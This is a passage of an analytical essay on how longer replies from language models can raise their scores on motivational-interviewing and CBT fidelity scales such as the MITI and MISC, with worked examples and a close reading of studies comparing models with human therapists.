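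Typical reply length can vary between versions of the same chatbot. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) compared four versions of a therapy chatbot, which averaged between 67 and 133 words per turn. The longer replies did not receive significantly higher ratings for empathy or for the relationship with the client, but the study had only 28 participants and could easily have missed a modest link.

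Replies can also be long because the task leaves no chance to follow up. On a forum, a good answer has to be complete, because the person asking may never write again. A therapist in session can ask one question and wait for the answer. Scholich and colleagues' script falls between the two, because the client kept writing but never responded to the replies.

The choice of moments to compare can widen the gap further. At the minimal-response moments that Qi picked, GPT-5.4 averaged 132 characters in Chinese against the counsellors' 5, but this ratio of about 25 is not a reasonable estimate for a whole session. With a prompt to prefer a minimal response while the client was still opening up, the model's average fell to 9 characters.

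## How coding rules turn longer replies into higher scores

Under MITI, a longer reply scores higher only if the extra words contain a behaviour that coders recognise and haven't already credited in the same turn. Counting rules differ between scales, so how much a model gains by writing 45 words where a therapist says "okay" depends on the scale.

### What one turn can earn

Moyers and colleagues tell coders to split each turn into utterances, give each utterance no more than one code and use each code only once per turn. If a therapist asks four questions in a row, the coder records one question. Coders also record no more than one reflection per turn, whether simple or complex. If any reflection in the turn is complex, they record a complex reflection.

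A turn also can't be coded for persuading both with and without the client's permission, so the ten behaviours allow at most eight codes per turn. To get all eight, a therapist would have to inform, persuade, question, reflect, affirm, seek collaboration, emphasise autonomy and confront before the client next speaks. Seeking collaboration means explicitly sharing power, for instance by asking permission to give advice. Emphasising autonomy means stressing that the decision belongs to the client. The four turns that Moyers and colleagues divide up as worked examples get only two or three codes each.

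Under these rules, a reply gains more from variety than from length. In one example from the manual, a client keeps failing at a diet, and the clinician answers with four sentences of reflection. Those 57 words count as one complex reflection, as do the seven words of "This is the last straw for you." A 96-word turn about drug use gets two codes, because 69 of its words make a single point, that the choice is the client's. A 51-word turn about eating more fruit and vegetables gets three, for giving information, emphasising autonomy and asking a question.

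Coders give no code to greetings, remarks about the temperature of the room, announcements of what comes next, reminders of the previous session, or "Okay, all right. Good." They also skip the therapist's own experiences, unless the therapist uses them to persuade the client. Sympathy such as "I know it's really hard to stop smoking" and general praise such as "Way to go!" get no code either. A specific comment on the client's strengths or efforts counts as an affirmation, but if the therapist keeps repeating affirmations, coders typically stop giving credit after the first two or three. A model would therefore gain very little by padding every reply with sympathy and compliments.

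Coders would probably count Gemma's 41-word reply about the client's father and his interest in sport as a complex reflection. They might also code the part about his "real commitment" as an affirmation if it stands as a separate thought. That makes one or two codes, compared with none for "Okay". Most of the gain comes from giving coders something to count in a turn that would otherwise get no code, and a seven-word reflection would have done that too.

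Splitting a long turn in two can raise the score, because Moyers and colleagues don't want therapists to get credit for a reflection that only introduces a question. Suppose a therapist mentions that the client hasn't gone back to the store where he stole some candy, and immediately asks whether he is avoiding it. The coder records only the question. If the therapist instead waits for the client to say "Right" before asking, the coder records a reflection and a question.

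A model in a replayed transcript can't pause like this, so coders have to decide whether each reflection that precedes a question stands on its own. The manual leaves much of this to their judgment. In one example, a client's boss has put him on probation. The therapist restates that he can't work overtime, then asks, "What do you make of that?", and gets codes for both a reflection and a question. This looks much like the candy example, so two coders could easily disagree about a model that reflects and then asks a question in most of its replies.

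The once-per-turn rule also limits penalties. Coders treat confronting the client and persuading without permission as contrary to MI. They record six unrequested tips as one instance of persuasion if a model gives them all in one reply, but as six if a therapist gives them over six turns. The MITI is therefore likely to understate how much advice long written replies contain when they are compared with short spoken ones.

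### From tallies to summary scores

Coders combine the tallies and global scores into six summary scores. Moyers and colleagues suggest thresholds for four of them.

| Summary score | Formula | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection-to-question ratio | total reflections ÷ total questions | 1 | 2 |
| Complex reflection percentage | complex reflections ÷ (simple + complex reflections) | 40% | 50% |
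| Technical score | (Cultivating Change Talk + Softening Sustain Talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | (Partnership + Empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Total MI-adherent | Seeking Collaboration + Affirm + Emphasizing Autonomy | none | none |
| Total MI non-adherent | Confront + Persuade | none | none |

Moyers and colleagues warn that the thresholds lack validity data, but they write in an appendix that there was enough empirical evidence to keep the first two from earlier versions. It is safer to treat them as rules of thumb.

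Each turn can count for at most one reflection and one question, so the reflection-to-question ratio is the share of turns that contain a reflection divided by the share that contain a question. Adding a first reflection to a turn raises the ratio, and adding a first question lowers it. Adding a second reflection to the same turn doesn't change it.

This limits the reflection-to-question ratio of models that often end their turns with a question. A model that reflects and asks in every turn gets a ratio of exactly 1, however long and perceptive its reflections are. In Qi's two collections of model-written dialogues, 44% and 67% of the counsellor's turns ended with a question mark, so the ratios would have been at most about 2.3 and 1.5 even if every turn had also contained a reflection.

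Coders can raise that ceiling by classing some of the questions as Seeking Collaboration, which removes them from the denominator and adds them to the MI-adherent total. In one of the manual's examples, "What would be helpful for you?" counts as Seeking Collaboration. A routine "What do you think of that?" may not qualify, because coders should give the code only when they see a real effort to share power.

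### An invented session of 60 turns

Suppose a therapist takes 60 turns in a session. In 25 of them the therapist says only "okay", which gets no code. Another 15 contain a question, 12 a simple reflection and 8 a complex reflection. The therapist speaks 600 words, an average of 10 per turn.

A model then rewrites all 60 turns while the client's words stay fixed. It writes a complex reflection in every turn and adds a question in 20 of them. Its replies average 45 words, for a total of 2,700.

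The middle column of the table shows a third version, in which the therapist replaces each "okay" with a seven-word complex reflection and changes nothing else.

| | Therapist | Therapist with 25 short reflections added | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 600 | 750 | 2,700 |
| Turns without a code | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Simple reflections | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Complex reflections | 8 | 33 | 60 |
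| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.33 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Complex reflection percentage | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Reflections per 100 words | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Complex reflections per 100 words | 1.3 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

In the original session, the therapist rates "fair" on both the ratio and the percentage of complex reflections, and the model rates "good" on both. Per 100 words, the therapist makes more reflections overall (3.3 against 2.2), but the model makes more complex ones (2.2 against 1.3). A study could therefore favour either side depending on which rate it reported, and rates per word are also biased towards whoever says less.

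The middle column better shows where the model's lead comes from. With only 150 extra words, the therapist matches the model's ratio of 3.0 and easily passes the "good" threshold for complex reflections. The other 1,950 words in the model's replies do not raise the ratio. In this example, the 25 turns without a code lower the therapist's ratio, and length otherwise has little effect on it.

Replacing "okay" with a reflection always adds to the reflection count, but a simple reflection can improve one summary score and worsen another. If the 25 added reflections were simple, the ratio would still rise to 3.0, but the complex percentage would fall from 40% to 18%, well below "fair".

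None of this shows that the therapist should have said "okay" less often. In the middle version, the therapist follows every remark with a reflection or a question and never just lets the client go on. The MITI has no code for letting a client go on, so coders can take it into account only in the global scores.

#### The 20-minute limit

The usual 20-minute audio segment limits the advantage of long replies, but a transcript doesn't. At about 145 words a minute, the therapist's 600 words take roughly 4 minutes to say and the model's 2,700 take nearly 19. If the client talks for 16 minutes, the original session lasts 20 minutes, but the model's version would take about 35 to read aloud.

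A coder who stopped after 20 minutes would hear about 35 of the model's 60 turns and count 35 complex reflections and about 12 questions. The totals would drop by more than 40%, but the ratio of reflections to questions would still be about 3.0, and the percentage of reflections that were complex would still be 100%. Researchers who code whole transcripts should therefore be especially careful with raw totals, such as the number of MI-adherent behaviours. Matching the time or number of turns would change those totals but have little effect on the two main summary scores.

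### Several reflections in one turn

A model that writes three reflections per turn scores higher on the complex reflection percentage, because coders class the whole turn as complex if any reflection in it is complex. The extra reflections don't raise its reflection-to-question ratio.

Suppose each reflection has a 40% chance of being complex, regardless of the others. With one reflection per turn, about 40% of turns will count as complex. With three, all of them are simple only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, so the other 78.4% of turns contain at least one complex reflection and count as complex. In general, if each of a turn's n reflections has probability p of being complex, the expected share of complex turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

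This result depends on the rule that coders record only a complex reflection when a turn contains both kinds. If they instead recorded at most one of each kind per turn, the percentage would rise much less, to about 46% for turns with three reflections. Of those turns, 78.4% would contain at least one complex reflection and 93.6% at least one simple reflection, and 78.4 ÷ (78.4 + 93.6) is about 46%. If coders recorded every reflection separately, the percentage would stay at 40%.

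| Reflections per turn | One code, complex if any is complex (MITI) | One code of each kind | Every reflection counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 46% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 47% | 40% |

The therapist in the invented session reflects in 20 turns, 8 of them complex. If the therapist made three reflections in each of those turns, each with the same 40% chance of being complex, about 16 of the 20 turns would be expected to count as complex. That would move the therapist from just reaching "fair" to well above "good". A therapist who always makes three reflections needs only about a 21% chance that each is complex to reach the "good" threshold of 50%.

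The effect is probably smaller in practice. Reflections in the same turn usually respond to the same remark by the client, so if the therapist has missed the point, all three may be simple. If they were always all simple or all complex, writing three instead of one would make no difference. Coders also have to choose "simple" when they can't decide.

Still, the percentage favours longer turns even with perfectly consistent coders. It also favours longer individual reflections, because a therapist who restates the client's words at length has more chances to add meaning to them and needs to do so only once. Researchers could check how much this matters in a particular study by counting every reflection in each turn and recalculating the percentage.

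### Scales that count more of what a therapist says

The MITI is a shorter instrument derived from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), according to CASAA. Coders using the MITI can finish in one pass through a recording. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, specifies three passes: one for global ratings, one for dividing the speech into utterances and one for coding them. MISC coders also classify what the client says, including change talk and sustain talk.

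Under the MISC, coders can give the same code several times in a turn, though Houck and colleagues set some limits. Coders shouldn't split up a reflection, however much information it contains, and they should count several questions of the same type about the same thing as one. They can also merge a run of factual information into a single long utterance.

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that the MISC and the MITI score differently. A client describes smoking as "same old routine". The counsellor replies, "It sounds like smoking is a regular part of your routine," then asks how the client feels about the routine and whether they ever feel differently. Under the MISC, this turn contains one simple reflection, one open question and one closed question, a reflection-to-question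 ratio of 0.5. MITI coders would record one reflection and one question, a ratio of 1. For a model that often asks two questions at once, switching from the MITI to the MISC could halve the ratio.

The MISC codes "okay" as Facilitate, although coders may skip it where it would interrupt something more important. The code doesn't count toward any of the summary scores, so minimal responses don't raise those scores. But the coded transcript shows how often the therapist let the client keep talking, which a MITI score sheet does not.

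MISC coders count sympathetic statements such as "That must have been difficult" as Support, an MI-consistent behaviour, while MITI coders would leave them uncoded. One MISC summary score is the percentage of MI-consistent responses among all MI-consistent and MI-inconsistent responses. Inconsistent responses include confronting the client and advising without permission. A longer reply can raise the percentage by adding consistent responses, even if it contains just as many inconsistent ones. If two therapists each advise without permission ten times, and one has 30 consistent responses while the other has 120, their percentages are 75% and 92%. Moyers and colleagues dropped similar percentages from the MITI, partly because they were uninformative for sessions with neither kind of behaviour.

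Ali and colleagues had language models apply the MISC to transcripts from a study of a chatbot that uses MI to encourage smokers to quit. The ten conversations that people also coded by hand contained 580 counsellor utterances and 241 client utterances. Since the two sides take turns, the chatbot's turns contained, on average, about 2.4 times as many utterances, or separate thoughts, as the client's.

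They also tested whether the summary scores predicted how much clients' confidence in quitting had changed a week later. Across 106 sessions, the reflection-to-question ratio had almost no relation to the change (a correlation of 0.10, not statistically significant). The trend in the client's own language was a better predictor, with a significant correlation of 0.28. Clients who moved from sustain talk towards change talk during the session tended to gain confidence.

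This result is weak evidence against the ratio as a guide to benefit. One chatbot probably produces similar ratios from session to session, which makes any correlation hard to detect, and the automated codes for the counsellor matched the human codes only 68% of the time. But the result supports coding the client's side as well, at least in live sessions, where the client can respond to what the model writes.

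#### Behaviour frequencies in BOLT

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of models with human therapists, used neither scale. It introduced BOLT, in which a language model labels each therapist turn (an "utterance" in the paper) with whichever of 13 behaviours it contains. The behaviours include six kinds of reflection, three kinds of question, two kinds of solution, normalising the client's feelings and teaching the client about treatment or symptoms. The frequency of a behaviour is the share of turns that contain it.

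Chiu and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models with 259 human motivational interviewing conversations, which earlier researchers had rated as high or low quality. GPT-4 offered problem-solving advice 31.9 percentage points more often than the average human therapist and normalised feelings 24.9 points more often. All four models also reflected on clients' needs and strengths more often than therapists in the high-quality sessions did. Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often resembled low-quality therapists, mainly because of the advice.

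Long replies could explain part of this pattern. A reply that reflects, reassures and then adds a suggestion gets a label for each, so longer replies raise a model's frequencies for good and bad behaviours alike. But length can't explain why GPT-4 asked about clients' experiences 14.2 points less often than the average therapist, because a longer reply has more room for a question.

Instructions also made a large difference. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-4 to focus less on solutions, the share of its turns with problem-solving fell from 47.6% to 26.5%. A separate instruction to ask more about experiences raised the share of turns with such questions from 29.9% to 57.0%. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but BOLT's counting method would have the same effect on a current model.

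| What the therapist says in one turn | MITI 4.2.1 | MISC 2.5 | BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | no code | Facilitate, outside the summary scores | usually no label |
| Three reflections | one code, complex if any is complex | one or more, depending on how the coder divides the turn | one label for each kind |
| Two questions on different topics | one code | two codes | one label for each kind |
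| "That must have been difficult" | no code | Support, which is MI-consistent | Normalising |
| Three unrequested suggestions | one Persuade | up to three Advise codes | one Problem-solving label |

### Ratings of the whole session

Global scores can fall when a therapist talks more, and they don't change by a fixed amount per word. Moyers and colleagues penalise clinicians who dominate the conversation, and they also suggest a lower Partnership score for one who gets permission to discuss a topic and then proceeds to "dump" too much information. If the once-per-turn rule hides some of a therapist's persuasion, coders can account for it in the Partnership score.

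Longer replies may instead raise empathy scores. One sign of a 5 is that the clinician uses many accurate complex reflections, and a therapist who talks more has more opportunities to make them. But frequent misinterpretation is a sign of a 2, so Gemma's guess about why the client took up sport might raise or lower the score, depending on whether the coder judged it accurate.

These effects can cancel out in the Relational score, which is the average of Empathy and Partnership. A model that scores 5 for Empathy and 2 for Partnership gets 3.5, which is "fair", and so does a quiet therapist who scores 3 and 4. A study that reports only the Relational score would find no difference between them, even though only the model's replies show a deep understanding of the client and take over the conversation. Researchers who suspect an effect of length should report Empathy and Partnership separately.

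The MISC also lists dominating the conversation as a sign of the lowest score for Collaboration. But a clinician who dominates the session and keeps the client on topic can get a 5 for Direction, another of its global ratings. Houck and colleagues warn that a high Direction score doesn't necessarily mean better MI, so it shouldn't be averaged with the other ratings.

Moyers and colleagues advise that global scores, which record a coder's overall impression, become difficult to assign in sessions shorter than 10 minutes, and that behaviour counts alone may be best for sessions of 2 to 5 minutes. This is a problem for studies of isolated replies or short chats, because behaviour counts are the scores that depend most on how much a therapist fits into each turn.

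#### Chatbot sessions on the CBT scale

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale also rates the session as a whole. Its items include setting an agenda, asking for feedback and assigning homework, which a therapist may need to do only once. Longer replies make it easier to cover them all, especially in a short session, but could lower the score on another item, which rates pacing and efficient use of time.

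Results on this scale don't all favour models. Dolan reports that the chatbot in Herbener's study reached the 40-point competence threshold in 30 of its 65 sessions and scored somewhat lower overall than the human practitioners, who averaged 40.3. The American Psychiatric Association's *Human Therapists Surpass ChatGPT in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2025) describes a survey in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees rated one text transcript from a chatbot and one from a human therapist. They rated the human higher, though two transcripts are far too few to generalise from.

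The trial by Rollwage and colleagues had the opposite result. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. Limbic, whose software was being tested, reports that 74.3% of the AI-powered sessions outscored the top tenth of human sessions, and that models with its software scored 43% higher on average than models without it. The difference between typing and generating text can't explain the second result, since it compares models with models, but the software may have changed the length of the replies as well as their content.

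In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), language models conducted CBT sessions with simulated patients, with each side speaking five times. Two licensed practitioners and an automated judge scored the sessions on all 11 items. The judge's scores agreed moderately with the practitioners', with an average rank correlation of 0.56.

Huang and colleagues then trained a small model to do well on the scale. With scores converted to a range of 0 to 1, the practitioners' average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Their ratings rose from 0.04 to 0.48 for setting an agenda and from 0.16 to 0.60 for asking for feedback.

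Gains like these may depend partly on reply length. A therapist who speaks ten words at a time would struggle to set an agenda, ask for feedback and assign homework in five turns.

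## A benchmark of ten models against an addiction psychiatrist

In Jha and colleagues' study, language models wrote several times as much as an addiction psychiatrist and scored much higher on motivational interviewing. The researchers measured reply length, penalised it in their ranking and warned that the scoring may have favoured the models. Their data help show how much of the models' lead could be due to length and how much probably came from other features of the study.

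### Models, transcripts and coders

Jha and colleagues chose ten models, three proprietary and seven open-weight, from LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used its scores for longer conversations, with a setting that discounts votes won by long or heavily formatted answers. This made them less likely to pick a model just because voters like long answers, but it did not shorten the replies the chosen models then wrote.

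All ten models wrote replies for 96 handcrafted transcripts. The best three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 3, then did the same for 34 recorded sessions with 30 patients, nearly all of them men seeking help with alcohol or opioids. In both sets, the client's words stayed the same regardless of what the models replied.

For each therapist turn, the model received the conversation so far and a long prompt about MI. Jha and colleagues set no word limit. They asked for human-sounding replies and warned that ending every reply with a question "can seem mechanistic". They also wrote that a reflection should add something to the discussion, which is close to the MITI's definition of a complex reflection. They wanted each reply to consist mostly of one or more MI skills, which they listed as open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries, and their list did not include minimal responses.

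A model that followed this prompt closely would make many complex reflections, ask few questions and rarely reply with only "okay". Those habits also earn high MITI scores. The psychiatrist had MI training too, but was trying to help a patient in a live session, without a written reminder of these skills before every turn.

The coders didn't know who had written the therapist's side of each transcript. Jha and colleagues checked their agreement on 100 transcripts using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the global scores, 0.94 for complex reflections and 0.99 for questions, but only 0.42 for Seeking Collaboration. The coders agreed exactly 66% to 71% of the time on the global scores and 56% of the time on complex reflections.

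The correlations may overstate how reliable the coders would be on competent sessions alone. Coders agree more easily when some sessions are very good and others very bad, and these 100 transcripts contained 329 codes for confronting the client. Jha and colleagues had also written a prompt for deliberately poor counselling, which told the model to be directive and impatient, and the sample probably included some of the resulting transcripts. Even so, disagreement between coders is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the recorded sessions.

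### Results from the recorded sessions

| | Psychiatrist | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflection percentage | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 or more |
| Median words per turn | 7 | Gemini 27, Gemma 45, Grok 45.8 |
| First places in 34 sessions | 7 | Gemini 26 |

The psychiatrist's ratio was "fair" by the thresholds that Moyers and colleagues suggest, and the psychiatrist's percentage of complex reflections was just below "fair". The models were well above "good" on both measures and scored above 4 on the global ratings.

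The psychiatrist wrote fewer words per turn than any of the models, even by the higher figure of 10.6 in Jha and colleagues' results table. That figure was probably calculated from session averages.

The three models' results suggest that length beyond about 27 words made little difference to the complex reflection percentage. Gemma and Grok wrote about two-thirds more per turn than Gemini, but all three scored between 96% and 99%, so the longer replies had almost no room to score higher. Jha and colleagues also found that, apart from leading models such as Grok and Gemini, the models seldom affirmed the client, emphasised autonomy or sought collaboration. This was true of Gemma despite its 45-word replies.

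A turn counts as complex if it contains one complex reflection, and Jha and colleagues note that the models often put several reflections in one turn. This could explain part of the gap. But if each of a model's reflections independently had the same 39% chance of being complex as the psychiatrist's, the model would need about seven reflections per turn to reach 96%, and seven would hardly fit into Gemini's 27 words. The models' individual reflections were therefore almost certainly complex more often than the psychiatrist's.

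Models don't always score this well. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Chinese-language models on 2,000 counselling dialogues that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of MI. The models made fewer complex reflections and had lower reflection-to-question ratios than counsellors in real MI dialogues. Jha and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, give 24% to 31% complex reflections and ratios of 1.1 to 1.3.

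The original dialogues came from the two collections in which Qi found that counsellors very often ended their turns with a question. GPT-4's rewriting may have kept that habit, which would help explain the low ratios. Training and instructions can evidently change a model's MITI scores a great deal.

### How replaying a session helps the model

In a replayed transcript, the model can benefit from questions that only the psychiatrist asked. In the session about the drunken father, the client said that his father drank his liquor straight. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?", and the client answered that his father would just gulp it down. Gemini instead reflected on the line the client drew between acceptable and unacceptable drinking. But the transcript still continued with the client's answer to the psychiatrist, which gave Gemini new material to reflect.

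That question lowered the psychiatrist's reflection-to-question ratio, while Gemini received the answer without a question. With a live client, Gemini's replies would have had to include some of these questions unless the client volunteered the information.

The models could also make the same point twice, because their input contained the psychiatrist's earlier turns but not their own earlier replies. Later in the session, the client said that the hospital had moved his mother to a palliative ward and that his wife understood this meant the end. The psychiatrist said, "Okay." Gemini called it "a shattering piece of news" and commented on the word "palliative". The client then said that this was where everything started, and Gemini commented on the word again in its next reply. Gemma began both replies with "It sounds like that was an incredibly difficult time".

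The second reply would sound repetitive in a live conversation, but coders working from the replay could record a reflection each time. Jha and colleagues had instructed the models not to repeat themselves, but the models could not detect when they did.

The psychiatrist's "Okay" seems too curt, and Gemini's 22 words might well have been kinder. But in the next turn the psychiatrist said, "You had a very strong connection with your mother," and the client replied that she was his god. With those nine words, the psychiatrist moved the conversation from the hospital ward to the client's relationship with her. We can't tell whether he would have said the same after any of the models' replies.

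Therapists also have practical work to do. Teferra and colleagues examined the turns in which their model's reply differed most from the therapist's. They found that therapists were more often clarifying something or closing the session, while the model was reflecting and keeping the conversation going. A therapist who did only what the model did might score higher on reflections but fail to close the session.

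Matching the replies for length would not remove the advantages a model gets from the free answers and the repetition. A model limited to seven words per turn would still benefit from both.

Jha and colleagues contrast their high scores with those of Oster and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4o hold 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. GPT-4o averaged 2.5 on the Technical score and 2.7 on the Relational score. Jha and colleagues suggest that the simpler prompt in that study may explain the difference. Holding a conversation may also have lowered GPT-4o's scores, because it had to deal with the consequences of its earlier replies.

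### The psychiatrist with unlimited time

In the handcrafted transcripts, the psychiatrist could take as long as she liked over each reply. Her turns were longer than those in the recorded sessions, and she did about as well as the best models. This is strong evidence that working conditions explain much of the models' lead in the recorded sessions. A specialist who has enough time can write the kind of replies that the MITI rewards, but a clinician in a live session has less time to think of them and often less reason to try.

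The comparison doesn't isolate length, because other conditions changed too. The psychiatrist was writing instead of speaking and had time to think. She was asked for the best possible reply, which would discourage minimal ones like "okay". The clients' words also came from different transcripts. Her replies may have scored higher because they were longer, or because she used the time to find better reflections, which would have scored just as well in seven words.

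An older study, *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024), did limit the length of the model's replies. It replayed 12 sessions about alcohol in the same way, with the client's words fixed, and asked the model to keep each reply under 150 characters, or about 25 words. Two researchers coded the results with the MITI.

| | Complex reflection percentage | Reflection-to-question ratio |
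|---|---|---|
| Steenstra: counsellors | 52% | 1.87 |
| Steenstra: model, about 25 words at most | 63% | 1.86 |
| Jha: psychiatrist, median 7 words | 39% | 1.2 |
| Jha: Gemini, median 27 words | 96% or more | 2.8 or more |

The limit may not explain most of the drop in the model's advantage. Steenstra and colleagues deliberately picked high-quality sessions, so their counsellors scored much higher than Jha and colleagues' psychiatrist. They also used a different model and prompt.

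Comparing the two models with each other is more informative. Gemini's typical reply was only slightly longer than the limit in the earlier study, yet Gemini scored far higher on both measures. The difference must come largely from something other than word count, most likely the model, the prompt or the sessions.

A higher share of complex reflections isn't necessarily better, either. Steenstra and colleagues had eight MI experts play clients in conversations with their virtual counsellor. The experts generally rated it well, but one criticism was that it relied too heavily on complex reflections. Jha and colleagues cite that criticism and call their own models' percentages unnaturally high.

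### The penalty for long replies

Jha and colleagues ranked the psychiatrist and the three models on each recorded session, and they counted brevity in a participant's favour. They used five measures: the Relational score, the Technical score, the reflection-to-question ratio, the complex reflection percentage and the median number of words per turn. The participant with the fewest words ranked first on the last measure. They then averaged the five ranks, and the lowest average won the session:

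average rank = (Relational + Technical + ratio + complex percentage + brevity) ÷ 5

Suppose that the participants who score higher on the four MITI measures also write longer replies.

| Rank on each of the four MITI measures | Brevity rank | Average with brevity | Average without brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (longest) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 (shortest) | 3.4 | 4.0 |

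The penalty brings the averages closer together but does not change their order. A participant who is best on all four measures still ranks first by a wide margin, even with the longest replies.

Brevity can decide closer comparisons, but it helped the psychiatrist little against Gemini. By median length, the psychiatrist would rank first for brevity and Gemini second, so Gemini would lose only one place for writing almost four times as many words. It would have lost the same one place by writing eight words per turn. In a session with that order, the psychiatrist would finish ahead of Gemini only if they did at least as well on the four MITI measures combined. If the psychiatrist were one place behind on those measures combined, the two would tie.

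The brevity measure probably helped Gemini more than it helped the psychiatrist. Gemini's replies were shorter than Gemma's and Grok's, which would put it one or two places ahead of them on that measure. Some of its 26 first places may therefore reflect brevity as well as MITI scores.

Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. If all three models score 100% for complex reflections, they tie for first and the psychiatrist comes fourth, whether the psychiatrist scores 39% or 95%. Going beyond the "good" thresholds still earns a better rank. A reflection-to-question ratio of 8.7, the highest among the three models, therefore ranks above one of 2.8, although the study gives no evidence that 8.7 is better for clients.

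The ranking also leaves out affirmations and statements that emphasise autonomy or seek collaboration. Jha and colleagues describe these as the spirit of MI and the behaviours most strongly related to change talk. Someone choosing a model for its MI skill would want those counts alongside the ranking.

The brevity measure makes the ranking somewhat less favourable to long replies, but it can't show how the models would have scored with shorter ones. To find that out, researchers would need to change reply length or estimate its effect on the scores.

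### How much the missing credit for "yeah" can explain

Jha and colleagues warn that the models' lead in the recorded sessions "may be a measurement artefact". They give the example of "yeah", which earns no credit even when it would be the better reply. They omit this warning when they report the models' lead in the abstract and conclusion.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap this could explain. Suppose coders record 100 questions and 120 reflections by a therapist, 47 of them complex. These figures match the psychiatrist's reflection-to-question ratio of 1.2 and complex reflection percentage of 39%. If the therapist replaced 160 minimal responses with complex reflections, the ratio would rise to 2.8, and 207 of the 280 reflections, or 74%, would be complex.

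If the psychiatrist made enough minimal responses, the lack of credit for them could therefore explain the whole gap between 1.2 and 2.8. It couldn't plausibly explain the gap between 39% and 96% by itself, because the psychiatrist would also have had to make most of the simple reflections complex.

One of those reflections shows why a lower score may not mean a worse reply. The client said that his life had changed in the past eight months and that he had had no issues while he was working. The psychiatrist answered, "Okay. So things changed in the last eight months," which coders would probably class as a simple reflection. Gemini wrote that things had been manageable for a long time, but that the months since work ended were "a completely different story". Its reply adds emphasis and is more likely to be coded as complex. But the psychiatrist's simple reflection was enough for the client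 to agree and begin talking about his mother's final illness.

The prompt may also partly explain why the models didn't say "yeah". In Qi's test, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response unless it was told to prefer one while the client was still opening up. With that instruction, it gave one at 97% of the chosen moments in Chinese and 82% in Japanese. Jha and colleagues' models might have given many more minimal responses with a similar prompt, and their MITI scores would probably have fallen. However, Qi's test doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could have judged for itself when to give a minimal response.

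### Telling the psychiatrist from a model

Jha and colleagues also asked two independent psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the therapist's side of a transcript. Both read all 96 handcrafted transcripts in three versions, one by the addiction psychiatrist, one by Gemini and one by Gemma, for a total of 576 judgements.

The raters were right 56% of the time, slightly better than the 52% or so they would have scored by guessing at random while answering "AI" as often as they did. Jha and colleagues instead compare the 56% with a chance accuracy of 67%, because models had written two-thirds of the transcripts, but 67% is the score the raters would have achieved by answering "AI" every time.

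The raters labelled 51% of the psychiatrist's transcripts as AI, compared with 57% of Gemini's and 60% of Gemma's. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the one for Gemma came close. The odds that a rater would label Gemma's transcripts as AI were 1.53 times those for the psychiatrist's (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.38). The raters agreed little more than they would have by chance. The test shows that they found the task very hard, but it doesn't rule out a modest difference that other raters might notice.

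Jha and colleagues take the result as a sign that the models' replies sound natural, even though the replies are wordy and often contain several reflections. That may be true of the handcrafted transcripts, in which the psychiatrist also wrote longer replies. In the recorded sessions, a reader could probably identify many of the psychiatrist's transcripts just by looking for one-word turns.

This also matters for the MITI scores. Jha and colleagues hid the source of each transcript from the coders, but the length of the replies in the recorded sessions may have revealed it. The guessing test didn't include those sessions, so it can't show whether this happened. If the coders did recognise the models, their expectations could have affected the global scores, which depend on an overall impression. Counts of questions and reflections are less open to that bias, although coders still have to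 judge whether each reflection is simple or complex.

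## How human raters respond to longer replies

Studies that simply ask raters for a score or a preference have no equivalent of the MITI's once-per-turn rule to limit the credit for extra words. Their raters usually favour the model, whose replies are usually longer.

### Physicians on a medical forum

The best-known example, from general medicine, is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The study randomly drew 195 questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of unlabelled answers and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 ratings. On a 5-point scale for empathy, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 and the physicians' averaged 2.15.

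ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. These figures are means, though they are sometimes cited as medians. The middle half of the physicians' answers ranged from 17 to 62 words, so a few long answers probably raised their mean.

Ayers and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the longer physician answers. Raters preferred ChatGPT 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time when it was among the longest quarter of answers.

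| Physician answers | Ratings that preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Shorter half | about 86% |
| Third quarter by length | about 81% |
| Longest quarter | 62% |
| All | 79% |

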